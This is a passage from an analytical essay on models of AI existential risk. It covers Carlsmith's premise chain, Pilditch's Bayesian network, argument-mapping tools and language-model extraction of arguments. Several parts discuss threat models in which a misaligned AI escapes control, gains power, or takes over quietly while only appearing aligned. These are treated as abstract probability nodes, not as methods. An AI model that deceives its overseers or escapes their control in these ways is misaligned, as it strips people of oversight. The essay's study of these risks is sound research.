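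The participants also found the fourth premise, with its threshold of $1 trillion in damage, unnatural. An AI could take over quietly through manipulation and economic pressure, or people could gradually hand power to a system that only appeared to be aligned. Neither requires an obvious disaster first. Someone who expects a quiet takeover must therefore either give the fourth premise a low probability, which makes them look optimistic, or stretch the meaning of "damage". The participants were also unsure whether spending on defence should count toward the trillion dollars.

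They found "advanced capability" too vague and wanted to replace it with measurable skills, such as hacking or spreading propaganda. The order in which AI acquires its abilities might also matter. An AI that understood its situation before it could plan well might make clumsy attempts at manipulation that served as a warning. One with advanced capabilities but little understanding of its situation might still do something extremely dangerous, such as releasing a bioweapon.

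The participants recommended raising the outside view's weight from the model's default to equal the inside view's. They noted that markets hadn't reacted as if transformative AI were near, and that few people outside the field had examined the arguments closely. In the earlier example, equal weights would lower the final credence from 6% to 5%. They also thought Carlsmith's model was biased toward optimism, but that simply switching to a model in which survival needs every step would be too pessimistic.

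### Rigs-to-Reefs

The modellers hoped their approach would reduce conflict as well as produce estimates. As evidence, they cited Rigs-to-Reefs, a project on what to do with the oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. By their account, oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen, government agencies and others had been deadlocked for decades. Using a model then focused the discussion on specific assumptions, objectives and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan. The state legislature passed it into law almost unanimously.

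This is encouraging, but it is one success, described by people who build and promote such models. They don't compare it with similar disputes in which nobody used a model, or in which a model failed to help, so it is hard to know how much the model helped here.

The dispute was also easier to settle in some ways, because the organisations had to choose what to do with existing platforms and could accept the same plan for different reasons. Carlsmith's reviewers, by contrast, disagree about what future AI systems will be like and whether people could control them.

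California's Rigs-to-Reefs model included options, whereas the AI model estimates a single probability. Adding a decision to the AI model, such as whether to delay a year for testing, would bring it closer to the California model, because Kokotajlo and Garfinkel might support the same policy even though their risk estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred.

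## Pilditch's Bayesian network of misaligned AI (2022)

The 2023 model kept Carlsmith's chain of premises. Toby Pilditch had argued a year earlier that multiplying probabilities along such a chain could badly mislead forecasters. He built a full Bayesian network in which one cause can affect several later events, and published it in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* (2022), an entry in the same Future Fund contest as Bates's essay.

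Pilditch wrote that he was an expert on modelling complex inference problems but not on AI. His background is in the psychology of reasoning. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) cites a study he led, which found that people can both overrate and underrate the effect of dependencies between pieces of evidence. His network is an attempt to let software handle these dependencies.

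### Means, motive and opportunity

Pilditch took his categories from research on legal reasoning, where an investigator asks whether a suspect had the means, motive and opportunity to commit a crime. He added the existence of AGI, since it doesn't exist yet, and the incentive to create and deploy it, since people would have to do both.

| Node | Category | Arrows from | Input for 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
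| Feasible: people can afford the computing power | Input | | 65% |
| Viable design: one that can plan and is strategically aware | Input | | 65% |
| Opacity: implementers can't see what the AGI is capable of | Input | | 50% |
| Susceptibility: the AGI's surroundings give it the levers for a catastrophe | Input | | 20% |
| Blindness: implementers don't understand those surroundings | Input | | 40% |
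| Misaligned goal | Motive | Viable design, blindness | |
| Escape from control | Opportunity | Viable design, blindness | |
| Enough power | Means | Viable design, susceptibility | |
| Incentive to build and deploy | Human incentive | Opacity, misaligned goal, escape, power | |
| AGI built | Existence | Feasible, viable design, incentive | |
| Existential catastrophe | Outcome | The five nodes above | |

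The "surroundings" are whatever people connect the AGI to, such as a company, an army or the internet. The viable design node has arrows to four other nodes, and the blindness node has arrows to two.

The table for a misaligned goal has four rows:

| Viable design? | Do implementers understand the surroundings? | Chance of a misaligned goal |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 80% |
| Yes | Yes | 60% |
| No | No | 0% |
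| No | Yes | 0% |

With the 2070 inputs, the chance of a misaligned goal is

0.65 × 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.208 + 0.234 = 44%

Escape from control has the same parents and the same conditional probabilities, so its chance is also 44%. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 0.44 × 0.44, or about 20%. In the network it is 31%, because both need a viable design and are more likely if implementers are blind.

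### The simulation and its results

Pilditch ran the network inside a simulation with two loops. The outer loop steps through the years, raising each of the five inputs in a straight line to its 2070 value and at a similar rate afterward. The inner loop runs the network 10,000 times for each year, each time drawing from distributions for the five inputs and for the 25 table entries that logic doesn't fix at zero. Each 2070 input has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so most draws for feasibility fall between roughly 50% and 80%.

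| | By 2043 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build AGI | 5.61% ± 2.65 | 31.55% ± 10.02 | 58.12% ± 11.63 |
| Misaligned AGI causes an existential catastrophe | | 1.68% ± 1.25 | 6.53% ± 4.32 |
| The same, assuming people have built AGI | | 5.32% ± 3.42 | 11.22% ± 6.86 |

The spreads are one standard deviation, in percentage points. Calculating by hand from the central values in the tables gives 1.58% for 2070 instead of 1.68%. The difference probably comes from how the simulation handles draws that would otherwise fall below 0% or above 100%.

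Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest, put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if people developed AGI by 2070, and the fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%. Pilditch's estimate of 5.32% was below the lower threshold, but adding one standard deviation raised it to 8.74%, above the threshold. He pointed this out and told the judges they could use the higher figure if they wished. The fund's team then resigned, and its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, filed for bankruptcy. Beckstead later wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay any prizes.

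### Does multiplying along a chain mislead?

Pilditch's case against chains begins with a toy example. Suppose there is a 30% chance that building AGI is feasible by some date, and an 80% chance that people build it if it is. The chance that they build it is

0.3 × 0.8 = 24%

He then adds a second parent, incentive, with a probability of 60%. If AGI is feasible, the chance that people build it is 90% with an incentive and 5% without one:

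0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 16.8%

Pilditch concluded that leaving out the incentive had caused a systematic overestimate. But the two calculations use different probabilities that people build AGI if it is feasible. In the second, that probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 56%. Putting 56% into the original chain gives 0.3 × 0.56 = 16.8%, the same answer as the larger network.

The 24% is therefore wrong only if the person who said 80% forgot that people might lack an incentive. Someone who considered this and still said 80% must think an incentive is more likely than Pilditch assumed, about 88% with his other numbers. The same mistake can also make the estimate too low. If someone had said 40% because they pictured a world with little incentive, the chain would have given 12%, and adding the incentive node would have raised it.

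Pilditch accepted that multiplying conditional probabilities is a valid use of the chain rule, but he thought it implied a single path from cause to effect. It doesn't. The rule works for any pattern of causes, as long as each number takes all the earlier steps into account. His own network can be written as a chain:

| Step, given all the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| There is a viable design | 0.65 |
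| It has a misaligned goal | 0.68 |
| It can escape control | 0.694 |
| It has enough power | 0.20 |
| People build it | 0.443 |
| It causes a catastrophe | 0.579 |
| Product | 1.58% |

Six numbers give the same answer as the whole network, but some of them are hard to guess. The third is slightly higher than the second because a misaligned goal is evidence that the implementers are blind to the danger, which also makes escape more likely. The last is even harder to guess. An implementer who can see the danger will usually have no incentive to go ahead, so the fact that people built the AGI suggests that they couldn't see the danger and will deploy the system. With a network, a person can answer simpler questions and leave this reasoning to software. Avoiding human error is a good reason to use Pilditch's method, but it doesn't show that chains are too simple for the problem.

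Pilditch also seems to be wrong about the usual effect of ignoring shared causes, which in his network is to make catastrophe look less likely than it is. A catastrophe there needs several things to happen together, and shared causes make that more likely. Someone who multiplied the overall probabilities of a misaligned goal, escape, power and AGI being built, and then allowed for incentive, would get about 0.5%, a third of the right answer. Pilditch illustrates the danger with a story in which the error goes the other way. In it, Abraham Lincoln points out that two reports of the same news are weak confirmation if both come from one source, so treating them as independent would make someone overconfident.

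Pilditch cites Carlsmith's discussion as exposing these errors. Carlsmith warns that people may fail to update on the earlier premises and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. In an argument for catastrophe, this tends to make the estimate too low.

The post *the multiple stage fallacy* describes how the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance. By the time Trump had passed four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave 74%. The post first argues that forecasters must multiply conditional probabilities. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the forecaster should raise the chance of surviving the fifth.

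### Where the numbers came from

The network has 68 table entries and five inputs, or 73 numbers in total. Of these, 43 are zeros that follow from logic, which leaves 30 to estimate. For example, the probability of building AGI without a viable design is zero. Pilditch colour-coded the table entries by whether they came from logic, from existing analyses, or from his own estimates, which he called plausible placeholders.

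Pilditch took his main published figures from Carlsmith, but two of them have a different meaning in his network. Carlsmith's 65% was the chance that building APS systems would be possible and affordable by 2070. Pilditch entered 65% for affordable computing power, which he attributed to analyses such as Cotra's, and another 65% for a viable design. Because the network treats the two as independent, the chance of both is 42%. If the chance of both is instead set to 65%, the chance that people build AGI by 2070 rises from 32% to about 49%, and the risk rises from 1.68% to about 2.6%.

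Carlsmith gave a 95% chance that a permanent loss of human power, if it happened, would be an existential catastrophe. Pilditch used 95% for the chance that a misaligned AGI with the means, opportunity and human backing would cause such a catastrophe. Pilditch kept roughly the original meaning of Carlsmith's 80% for incentives, and applied it whenever there is no danger or the implementers can't see it.

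Pilditch supplied the inputs for opacity, susceptibility and blindness himself. He also supplied the 50% chance that people build a feasible AGI without any real incentive, and the 60% and 80% for misalignment, although he referred readers to Carlsmith for the reasoning behind those two figures. He called the reduced incentives for visibly dangerous systems speculative.

Susceptibility matters most for the comparison with Carlsmith. Raising it from 20% to 65% would by itself bring the network's answer to about 5%, Carlsmith's original estimate. Pilditch presented his low result as what happens "once structural disentanglement is taken into account". He didn't test this by putting the same beliefs through both a chain and a network, and the six-step chain shows that the structure would have made no difference.

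He also noted that another recent analysis, evidently Bates's, reached a very similar figure. This agreement is weak support, because Bates's own simulations imply a higher risk.

### Which inputs move the forecast

Pilditch listed sensitivity analysis as future work, including a ranking of the nodes by how much learning about each would reduce uncertainty. He hadn't done it when he amended the post for a second contest in spring 2023, under the username TD_Pilditch. His tables contain enough data for a simple version, shown in the next table, which moves one input at a time by one standard deviation and keeps the others at their central values. With every input at its central value, the risk is 1.58% by 2070.

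| Input | Central value | Risk if lower | Risk if higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | 20% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Opacity | 50% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Feasibility | 65% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Viable design | 65% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Blindness | 40% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Susceptibility ranks first partly because Pilditch gave every input the same spread, and 14 points is a much larger share of 20% than of 65%. Still, he saw arguments for a wide range of susceptibility values and strongly recommended more research on them. For example, more connected infrastructure would make the world more vulnerable, but frightening accidents might lead countries to separate their systems.

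The ranking changes if we assume that people have built AGI. AGI must then be feasible and have a viable design, so the probabilities of those two inputs no longer affect the result, and the 5.32% doesn't depend on timelines. This was useful in 2023, when TD_Pilditch wrote that the feasibility input had probably risen since the release of GPT models. He kept the old figures and focused on the risk given AGI. Setting both timeline inputs to 100% would raise the overall risk by 2070 to about 4%.

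It also means that the increase from 5.32% in 2070 to 11.22% in 2100 comes entirely from opacity, susceptibility and blindness. The amended post describes this curve as "derived from base principles (rather than assumed)". Its shape comes from combining the inputs, but Pilditch assumed that all three would keep rising. He mentioned reasons to doubt this, such as better tools for understanding AI systems. An expert who expected those tools to make AI systems less opaque could put a falling line in the opacity node and might find that AGI gets safer the later it comes. Whether delay makes AGI safer is an important disagreement, and the model's answer depends on one person's guess.

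### What the network can show about experts

No expert filled in the network, so it can't show where any two experts disagree. The spreads around its results don't measure disagreement either. Pilditch meant the ranges to cover some disagreement, but in the reviews of Carlsmith's report, Wallace gave 10% for timelines, almost four standard deviations below Pilditch's 65%.

The network's structure could still help show where experts disagree, a problem that the reviews left unsolved. Suppose one expert puts blindness at 10% and another at 90%, and they agree on everything else. If they were asked for the probability of each step in a chain, the first would give 62% for a misaligned goal and 63% for escape given misalignment, while the second would give 78% for each. The log-ratio method would attribute their disagreement almost equally to the two steps. In Pilditch's network, they can see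 that they differ only on blindness. Carlsmith's reviewers may have disagreed about a similar cause that affects several steps. Takeoff speed is one likely candidate, but the network has no node for it.

Experts would probably also disagree about the incentive table. Pilditch puts the probability of an incentive to build an AGI at 1% if implementers can see that it has misaligned goals and could escape control, because he can't see why anyone would want it. Carlsmith thought competition and differences in caution might lead some developers to deploy systems they knew could be dangerous. Replacing the 1% with 50% would raise the network's estimate of the risk by 2070 from about 1.6% to 2.4%.

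Pilditch hoped that other people would correct the model or build rival models to compare with it, but the original post has no comments. An interviewer who wanted to calculate only the overall risk from an expert's answers could ask for 16 numbers instead of 30. A catastrophe requires a misaligned goal, escape and power together, so only the two rows of the incentive table with all three can affect that risk, and the interviewer could skip the other 14.

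## Argument-mapping platforms and the AI risk debate

Pilditch hoped others would correct his network or build rival ones, but readers could only comment below his post. Argument-mapping software lets many people add claims and objections to a shared diagram. The main tools differ in what a user can add and in what a link between two claims means.

Kialo, a discussion website, puts a thesis at the top of a tree. Users add claims for and against it, then claims for and against those. Debate Map, an open-source website, breaks reasoning into single sentences. It separates theses, which make claims, from arguments, which support or oppose them. Its users can rate how probable a claim is and how relevant an argument is, then compare their beliefs with other people's.

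Argdown is a text format for argument maps. The writer marks indented lines with a plus for support or a minus for an objection, and software turns the text into a diagram. Language models can also write Argdown.

The Argument Interchange Format (AIF) is a standard for storing argument maps so that different programs can share them. It represents every inference as a node, separate from the claims that the inference connects, so an objection to the inference itself, called an "undercut", can attach to that node.

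### What a Kialo vote measures

Kialo's *About Voting*, a help page for the classroom version of the site, explains that users rate each claim's impact on the claim directly above it, from 0 to 4. Impact combines a claim's veracity (how true or persuasive it is) with its relevance. The thesis has no claim above it, so users vote only on its veracity. Voting is off until someone in charge of the discussion turns it on.

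According to the help page, impact is veracity plus relevance, but a true claim that has no bearing on the claim above it has little impact. Adding the two would still give that claim about half the maximum impact, so multiplying them fits the explanation better.

A single score can't show why a voter has doubts. Suppose someone supports "AI will improve quickly near the human level" with the claim that the human neocortex is uniform. One voter gives this claim a 2 because neuroscientists might be wrong about the neocortex, while another is sure they are right but also gives it a 2 because facts about brains may have little bearing on AI. The MTAIR map's classifier kept these two doubts separate.

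Averaging votes also hides disagreement, since ten votes of 2 have the same average as five votes of 0 and five of 4. In the comments on *Kialo*, a post about the site on the forum LessWrong, a Kialo representative agreed that displaying the average wasn't ideal and pointed out that users can switch between different people's votes, which anyone studying a disagreement would need to do.

Votes on the arguments also don't change the score of the claim above them. A user can give every objection a 4 and still give the thesis a 4, and the tree doesn't record the reason.

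One classroom discussion on Kialo has the thesis that AI's impact on society is more harmful than beneficial. The first three claims on the pro side are that AI can take over routine tasks, speed up innovation and personalise services. These are benefits of AI, so they belong on the con side. A LessWrong commenter had asked whether a "pro" should support the claim above it or just describe a good outcome. If students find the innovation claim true and relevant and give it a 4, the tree will show strong evidence that AI is harmful. This is a student exercise, and experienced users would probably catch the mistake, but votes can't correct it because they measure how strong a claim is, not which side it supports.

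The tree structure itself causes other problems. Another commenter described a case in which claim C supports B and B supports A, but C has no bearing on A. For example, a game-playing program that exploits a bug may be good evidence that AI systems pursue unintended goals, and unintended goals may be a good reason to fear a catastrophe. A critic might accept both links and still think that bugs in games are no evidence about catastrophes. On Kialo, the critic can raise that objection only in a comment, which doesn't affect the scores.

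A third commenter thought the most valuable contributions are neither pros nor cons, because they clarify a question or make it moot. Drexler's proposal to stop picturing superintelligence as a single agent is a good example. Kialo's representative replied that a discussion can have several competing theses, which would make room for a proposal like Drexler's, though someone must first think of it.

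Contributors to an open argument tree can add objections that a fixed model leaves out. *Artificial intelligence poses an existential risk to humanity*, a public tree of nested objections, includes the argument that a superintelligence would find digital manipulation or resources in space more efficient than dismantling Earth's life support. Contributors could add Goertzel's suggestion that such an AI might go elsewhere and leave us alone in the same place, whereas Baum and colleagues' fault tree had no node for it.

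### Müller and Cannon's attack on Bostrom's argument

*Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on a public map in AIF, begins with the claim that there will be a singularity, here the arrival of superintelligence through runaway improvement, and bases it on essays by I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge. Next comes Bostrom's case that superintelligence could threaten humanity, followed by an attack from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who deny that the conclusion follows from the premises. In outline:

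```
Superintelligent AI will arrive ------+
                                      +--> [inference] --> AI threatens
Any level of intelligence can go      |         ^          humanity
with almost any goal -----------------+         |

|
                  "Intelligence" means different things
                  in the two premises
```

The first premise is about general intelligence, the broad ability people have, which includes thinking about whether a goal is worth pursuing. The second premise, orthogonality, is most plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to achieve the goals one already has. If Müller and Cannon are right, a machine intelligent enough to escape human control might also be able to question a foolish goal.

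A plain pro-and-con tree would have to attach this objection to one of the premises, although Müller and Cannon could accept both. AIF attaches it to the inference, so a defender of Bostrom can see that the inference is what needs defending. The commentary suggests one reply, that orthogonality holds for both kinds of intelligence.

The map also shows a missing premise. Bostrom's version of the argument depends on a singleton, a single power with no serious rivals, while Müller and Cannon's restatement depends only on the singularity. To get from the singularity to a singleton, a defender has to add the premise that the leading project will pull far enough ahead to suppress its competitors. Someone who expects slower growth could accept the singularity and reject that premise.

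But whether the attack applies to Bostrom's argument depends on a choice by the mapmaker. Müller and Cannon's restatement also omits instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek similar means, such as resources. The mapmaker judged the two versions to be essentially the same argument and gave their inferences a single identifier, so when software merges the maps, the objection to the restatement becomes an objection to Bostrom. A defender who thought the omitted thesis was important would keep the inferences separate, and Bostrom's would have no objection attached.

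The research group AI Impacts made a spreadsheet that matches claims about AI risk across authors. In *A mapping of claims about AI risk*, the group cautioned that the matched concepts are closely related but not identical, and that some entries are steps in an argument while others are items from a list of problems.

### When the last reply wins

*Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* also covers the philosopher David Chalmers's argument for the singularity. His amplification premise is that AI somewhat beyond the human level will lead to AI far beyond it. He considered several "defeaters", or reasons this might not happen. AIF software can evaluate such a dispute by finding its extensions, which are sets of claims that a person could hold together while answering every attack on them.

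| Stage | What the map contains | Extensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The premise against four defeaters: lack of motivation, diminishing returns, deliberate prevention and lack of resources | Two: accept the premise, or accept the defeaters |
| 2 | Chalmers's answer to each defeater | One: accept the premise |
| 3 | A critic's "complexity brake", aimed at his answer on diminishing returns | One: reject the premise |
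| 4 | A reply that his answer defeats the complexity brake too | Two again |

In reply to the diminishing-returns objection, Chalmers argues that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The complexity brake is the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The mapmaker invented the exchange in the last two stages to show how the evaluation works.

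The verdict changes at every stage, however strong or weak the new argument is. Suppose two people reach stage 4 and disagree only about whether the complexity brake is real, with one putting the probability at 10% and the other at 90%. If nothing else could stop amplification, the first should give the premise a probability of 90% and the second 10%, but the software gives both the same pair of extensions.

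The map still points to the right question, which is how hard it is to improve an AI. MTAIR traced most of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano to a node on the same question. The mapmaker also considered finding gaps by rejecting any claim with an unanswered question attached. That would draw attention to weak spots, but anyone could block a claim just by asking about it.

### A public tree with probabilities

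In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built a website where users put their own probabilities on a tree of scenarios. Herrington and colleagues (2026), in *We made a map of the doom debate*, described its structure:

```
Existential catastrophe within a chosen number of years
   |-- AI doesn't make it more likely
   |-- AI makes it more likely
         |-- The danger comes from several AIs
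         |-- The danger comes from a single dominant AI
               |-- It has no internal model of the catastrophe
               |-- It has an internal model of the catastrophe
                     |-- It expects the catastrophe
                     |-- It doesn't expect the catastrophe
```

The tree ends in five scenarios. A complete set of answers has nine numbers, four that determine how likely each scenario is and five that give the chance of catastrophe in each. The website multiplies each scenario's probability by its chance of catastrophe and adds up the results.

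Its "crux analysis" is close to the swapping method used on Ann and Bob. In the team's example, person A puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if the danger comes from several AIs, and person B puts it at 15%. Adopting B's number would raise A's overall forecast by 2.2 percentage points, while adopting A's number would lower B's forecast by 2.4 points. The changes differ because A's other answers imply a 44% probability of that scenario and B's imply 48%. The website shows both changes and has a separate sensitivity analysis, so users are less likely to mistake an influential node for a disputed one.

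The website includes AI-generated estimates of how prominent figures would answer, inspired by their public statements. Comparing two of these shows where an AI system's guesses about two people differ, which is much weaker evidence of disagreement than the numbers Carlsmith's reviewers supplied themselves.

The team wanted a structure that people could accept whatever their views, so it divided the future into logical alternatives, such as one dominant AI or several. The resulting tree was neutral but left out much of what people argue about. Commenters wanted it to include takeoff speed, the difficulty of alignment and the chance that governments would act. Some thought the questions about the AI's internal model were irrelevant to their forecasts. The team conceded in reply that parts of any shared structure would be meaningless to some people and essential to others.

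Forecasters whose estimates depend on how hard alignment is have to express that belief through the chance of catastrophe in several scenarios. The crux analysis will then show several small disagreements instead of one large one, as happened with takeoff speed in Carlsmith's chain.

Users can also misunderstand the definitions. In a second post with almost the same title, *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, the team explained that an AI "expects" a catastrophe if it accurately understands how its actions change the probability of one. An AI that knowingly took a 5% risk of catastrophe would therefore count as expecting it. A user who had read only the label would probably put that AI in the opposite branch.

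In *Are we locked into p(doom)*, one participant recalled that several of the builders made their own versions of the tree. The version this participant worked on split "dangerous AI occurs" into the model's capacity, with about a dozen nodes below it, and its external environment, with only two. Those two were arguably certain already, so assigning them probabilities was almost pointless.

### Why few people use these tools

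A new user has to learn to break a line of thought into single claims and attach each one to the right parent. Many people won't bother, so the maps stay sparse and give later visitors little reason to contribute. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded 74 stars for Debate Map's code in January 2025, almost eight years after the project began. That is a small number for a public tool of that age, though stars are only a rough sign of interest among programmers.

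Some supporters have proposed richer "epistemic maps", whose nodes could include studies, datasets and assumptions, with a label on each link such as "relies on" or "conflicts with". If a study turned out to be flawed, the software could flag every claim that depended on it. In the AI debate, it could flag every timeline based on a particular estimate of the brain's computing power. But contributors would have even more to learn, because they would need to choose a label for each link.

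The blogger Scott Alexander turns down every grant application he receives for a project of this kind, and explained why in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* (2026). A map can link "lockdowns hurt the economy" to "lockdowns are bad", but the conclusion depends on how much they hurt it, what they achieve and how one weighs the two. Adding more boxes helps a little, but eventually the format gets in the user's way. Alexander also thinks these projects have almost none of the users they are meant for, because people online want to state opinions or embarrass opponents, and few look for a longer and more careful argument.

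He gave the example of a 2025 panel on why people disagree about AI risk. The participants came closest to an answer when they suggested that some people put a lot of weight on the theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, while others distrust such arguments and assume that things rarely change very fast. Neither group has a fact wrong or commits a fallacy.

A strong objection to pro-and-con trees is that they have no place to record distrust of theory in general. The objection is weaker against the 2023 MTAIR model, where users decide how much weight to give the inside view, though the model can't determine how much trust a theoretical argument deserves.

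Jamie Joyce, who runs the Society Library, a nonprofit that maps public debates, wrote a reply titled *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* and had the language model Claude rewrite it in Alexander's style. It argues that Alexander's questions about lockdowns are what a good map contains, each with its own evidence and objections. The Society Library's maps use more than twenty kinds of relation, including "qualifies", "presupposes" and "makes less probable", and can also include probabilities. They are meant for people outside the argument, such as a council member who has to vote tomorrow and hasn't read the research.

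Her main example is a map of the debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. It contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence. The work took about 8,000 hours, or more than 80 minutes per item, and was still unfinished when the grant ran out. The organisation now uses AI to build maps ten times as large. *Society Library seeking contributions for canonical AI Safety debate map* (Filmer, 2023) reported that it had also begun a map of the AI risk debate and wanted experts to suggest papers, articles, group chats and positions.

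The extra relations would fix some of Kialo's problems. "Presupposes" could mark the missing step from the singularity to a singleton, and "qualifies" would cover clarifications. But "makes less probable" gives only the direction of an effect, so someone still has to estimate its size. If each item in a map the size of Diablo Canyon's were a yes/no node with one parent, a Bayesian network would need about 11,700 probabilities. By comparison, Carlsmith asked his reviewers for six, and some reviewers didn't provide all of them.

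A probability calculated from someone's inputs can also misrepresent what they believe. *It's dangerous to calculate p(doom) alone, take this* uses the claim "scaling continues" as an example. Someone listing what it depends on would probably forget some requirements, which would make the calculated probability too high, and some alternative routes, which would make it too low. If they then adjust the inputs until the answer looks right, they learn nothing new from the calculation.

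Joyce agreed with Alexander that disagreements are often about frames instead of facts, and that the cruxes of real debates usually concern how to weigh different kinds of evidence. A large library of arguments would therefore help experts much less than it would help Joyce's council member. Kokotajlo and Garfinkel, for example, had both reviewed Carlsmith's report, so ignorance of its arguments can't explain why their answers differed by a factor of about a hundred.

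### Evidence that maps help

Joyce's evidence is mostly testimony. More than thirty university students learned the Society Library's methods and said this gave them "new sight", and a senator and a think tank asked the organisation which policy they should support. This shows that some people value the maps, but not that the maps improved anyone's judgment.

The AI Safety Camp team reported that, while dividing up the scenarios, its members noticed they had been assuming a dangerous AI must intend harm. They then considered powerful AIs that are otherwise aligned but make mistakes, and came to think this scenario significantly more likely than before. They learned this by building the tree, so someone who only enters numbers in the finished version may not get the same benefit.

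People commonly use argument maps to teach critical thinking, as Wikipedia notes. Even if mapping improves students' reasoning, it might not make experts agree more, because better reasoners may also find new objections to an opponent's view. To test this directly, researchers could recruit pairs of people with very different forecasts of AI catastrophe and randomly assign each pair to build a map together or just talk. They would then measure how well each person could explain the other's reasons and how far apart their forecasts still were. The AI Safety Camp posts and *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* report no such test.

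## Maps and networks extracted by language models

The Society Library's power-plant map took thousands of hours to make, but a language model can draft a map of a paper's argument in minutes. Two research projects have tried using language models to map the AI debate. One turns a written argument into a Bayesian network. The other breaks down what podcast guests said about AI and looks for the premises they disagree on.

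### From a paper to a network

Meyer built the first, a prototype called AMTAIR (Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling), for the thesis that also described MTAIR's achievements. AMTAIR works in two passes. In the first, a language model reads a paper and writes its causal structure in Argdown. A person can check this text or view it as a diagram before the software works out which probabilities the network needs and writes a question for each.

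In the second pass, a language model answers the questions from the paper. The answers go into BayesDown, which Meyer defines as an extension of Argdown that includes probabilities. Here is Ann's argument in a simplified version of the format, without the rows for worlds where capable AI never arrives:

```
[Catastrophe]: AI causes an existential catastrophe
    if misaligned: 0.5      if aligned: 0
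  + [Misaligned]: The AI's goals differ from what people intended
      if capable AI arrives: 0.5
    + [Arrival]: Highly capable AI arrives
        0.8
```

The software converts this into a network and displays it on an interactive page. Meyer tried the process on a textbook example about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, then on Carlsmith's report.

Extracting the diagram before the probabilities is sensible because a missing arrow is easier to spot before the numbers are added. Extracting the probabilities is harder, since few papers contain all the ones a network needs. A binary node with three binary parents, for example, needs eight probabilities, and the paper might give one. The language model has to make up the other seven, and in the finished table they look just like the one the author wrote. An extracted network therefore needs colour-coding like Pilditch's even more than his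 own did, because the guesses aren't the author's.

### How Meyer checked the results

Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer extracted the arguments of two papers by hand for comparison. One paper was Carlsmith's, and the other, by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, is about how current and near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. According to *Bucknall Case Study*, an appendix to the thesis, the second paper made a good test because it explicitly discusses several causal pathways to catastrophe.

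Meyer reports that, as expected, the extractions agreed in structure and varied in their probabilities. This relieved Meyer, who had worried about building personal intuitions into the software through the wording of its instructions or the choice of papers. The abstract still calls the extraction "imperfect" and the validation "preliminary".

Two papers are far too few to estimate an error rate, and Carlsmith's argument is about the easiest in the field to extract because he numbered his premises and gave each a probability. According to the thesis, the software turns weeks of manual work into minutes of computation, but that leaves out the time for checking if a person then has to verify every arrow and number. Some of the performance it describes is a projection, as the heading "(Expected) Performance Characteristics" indicates.

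Another appendix, *The Validation Frontier*, raises a deeper problem. Reasonable experts disagree about the structure of an argument, so there may be no single correct extraction to compare with. This is true of the diagram and of probabilities that a reader has to infer, but where Carlsmith stated a number, an extraction with a different one is wrong. A useful test would score the numbers an author stated separately from those a reader had to infer.

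### A slip in six numbers

The thesis itself contains an error of this kind. It lists the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises as 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%, and gives a total of 5%.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 95% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 65% |
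| Product | 5.1% | 6.4% |

The probabilities in the thesis don't multiply to the total it gives. Comparing the columns suggests that this is because three of Carlsmith's numbers are in the wrong places and one 40% has become 50%.

Multiplying the six numbers reveals only the second mistake. If someone changed the 50% back to 40%, the product would be the correct 5.1%, but three premises would still have the wrong probabilities.

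Those three matter a lot to anyone studying disagreement. With Carlsmith's real numbers, the sixth premise, that losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe, accounts for 1% of the gap between him and Kokotajlo, because they gave it 95% and 98%. With the thesis's numbers it accounts for 21%, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the two men disagree substantially about it.

It makes no difference here whether a person or a language model made the error. Anyone can check six numbers against Carlsmith's report, but errors are harder to find in a network with dozens of table entries, because any set of entries between 0 and 1 produces a consistent answer and the software won't flag a wrong one. At a minimum, each number should come with the sentence it was taken from, and the software should compare its final answer with any total the author gave. Checking the numbers against their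 source sentences would have caught all four wrong numbers in the thesis, and comparing totals would have caught one.

Today's models are much better than those of early 2025 and would probably make fewer such mistakes. But even finding the arguments in a text is still difficult. In a competition on that task, Touché's *Generalizability of Argument Identification in Context 2026* (2026), the top-listed system used GPT-5.2 and scored 0.80 out of 1 on datasets kept back for the test, using a measure that penalizes both missed arguments and false alarms. The competition wasn't about AI disputes, and the task is much simpler than building a network. Errors also compound, so a program that got each premise right 80% of the time, independently, would get all five premises of an argument right only 33% of the time.

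### Premises from a podcast

In the other project, *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests usually talk for two or three hours. The first version, from December 2025, covered 463 episodes and 408 speakers. A revised version from September 2026 includes some newer episodes, and the figures below come from it unless stated otherwise.

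Their software, PEEL, has two language models extract each argument separately. A third model compares the results and produces a final version. PEEL sorts every premise into one of five types, shown here with examples from its analysis of LeCun and Yampolskiy.

| Type | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | What is or was true | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely (Yampolskiy) |
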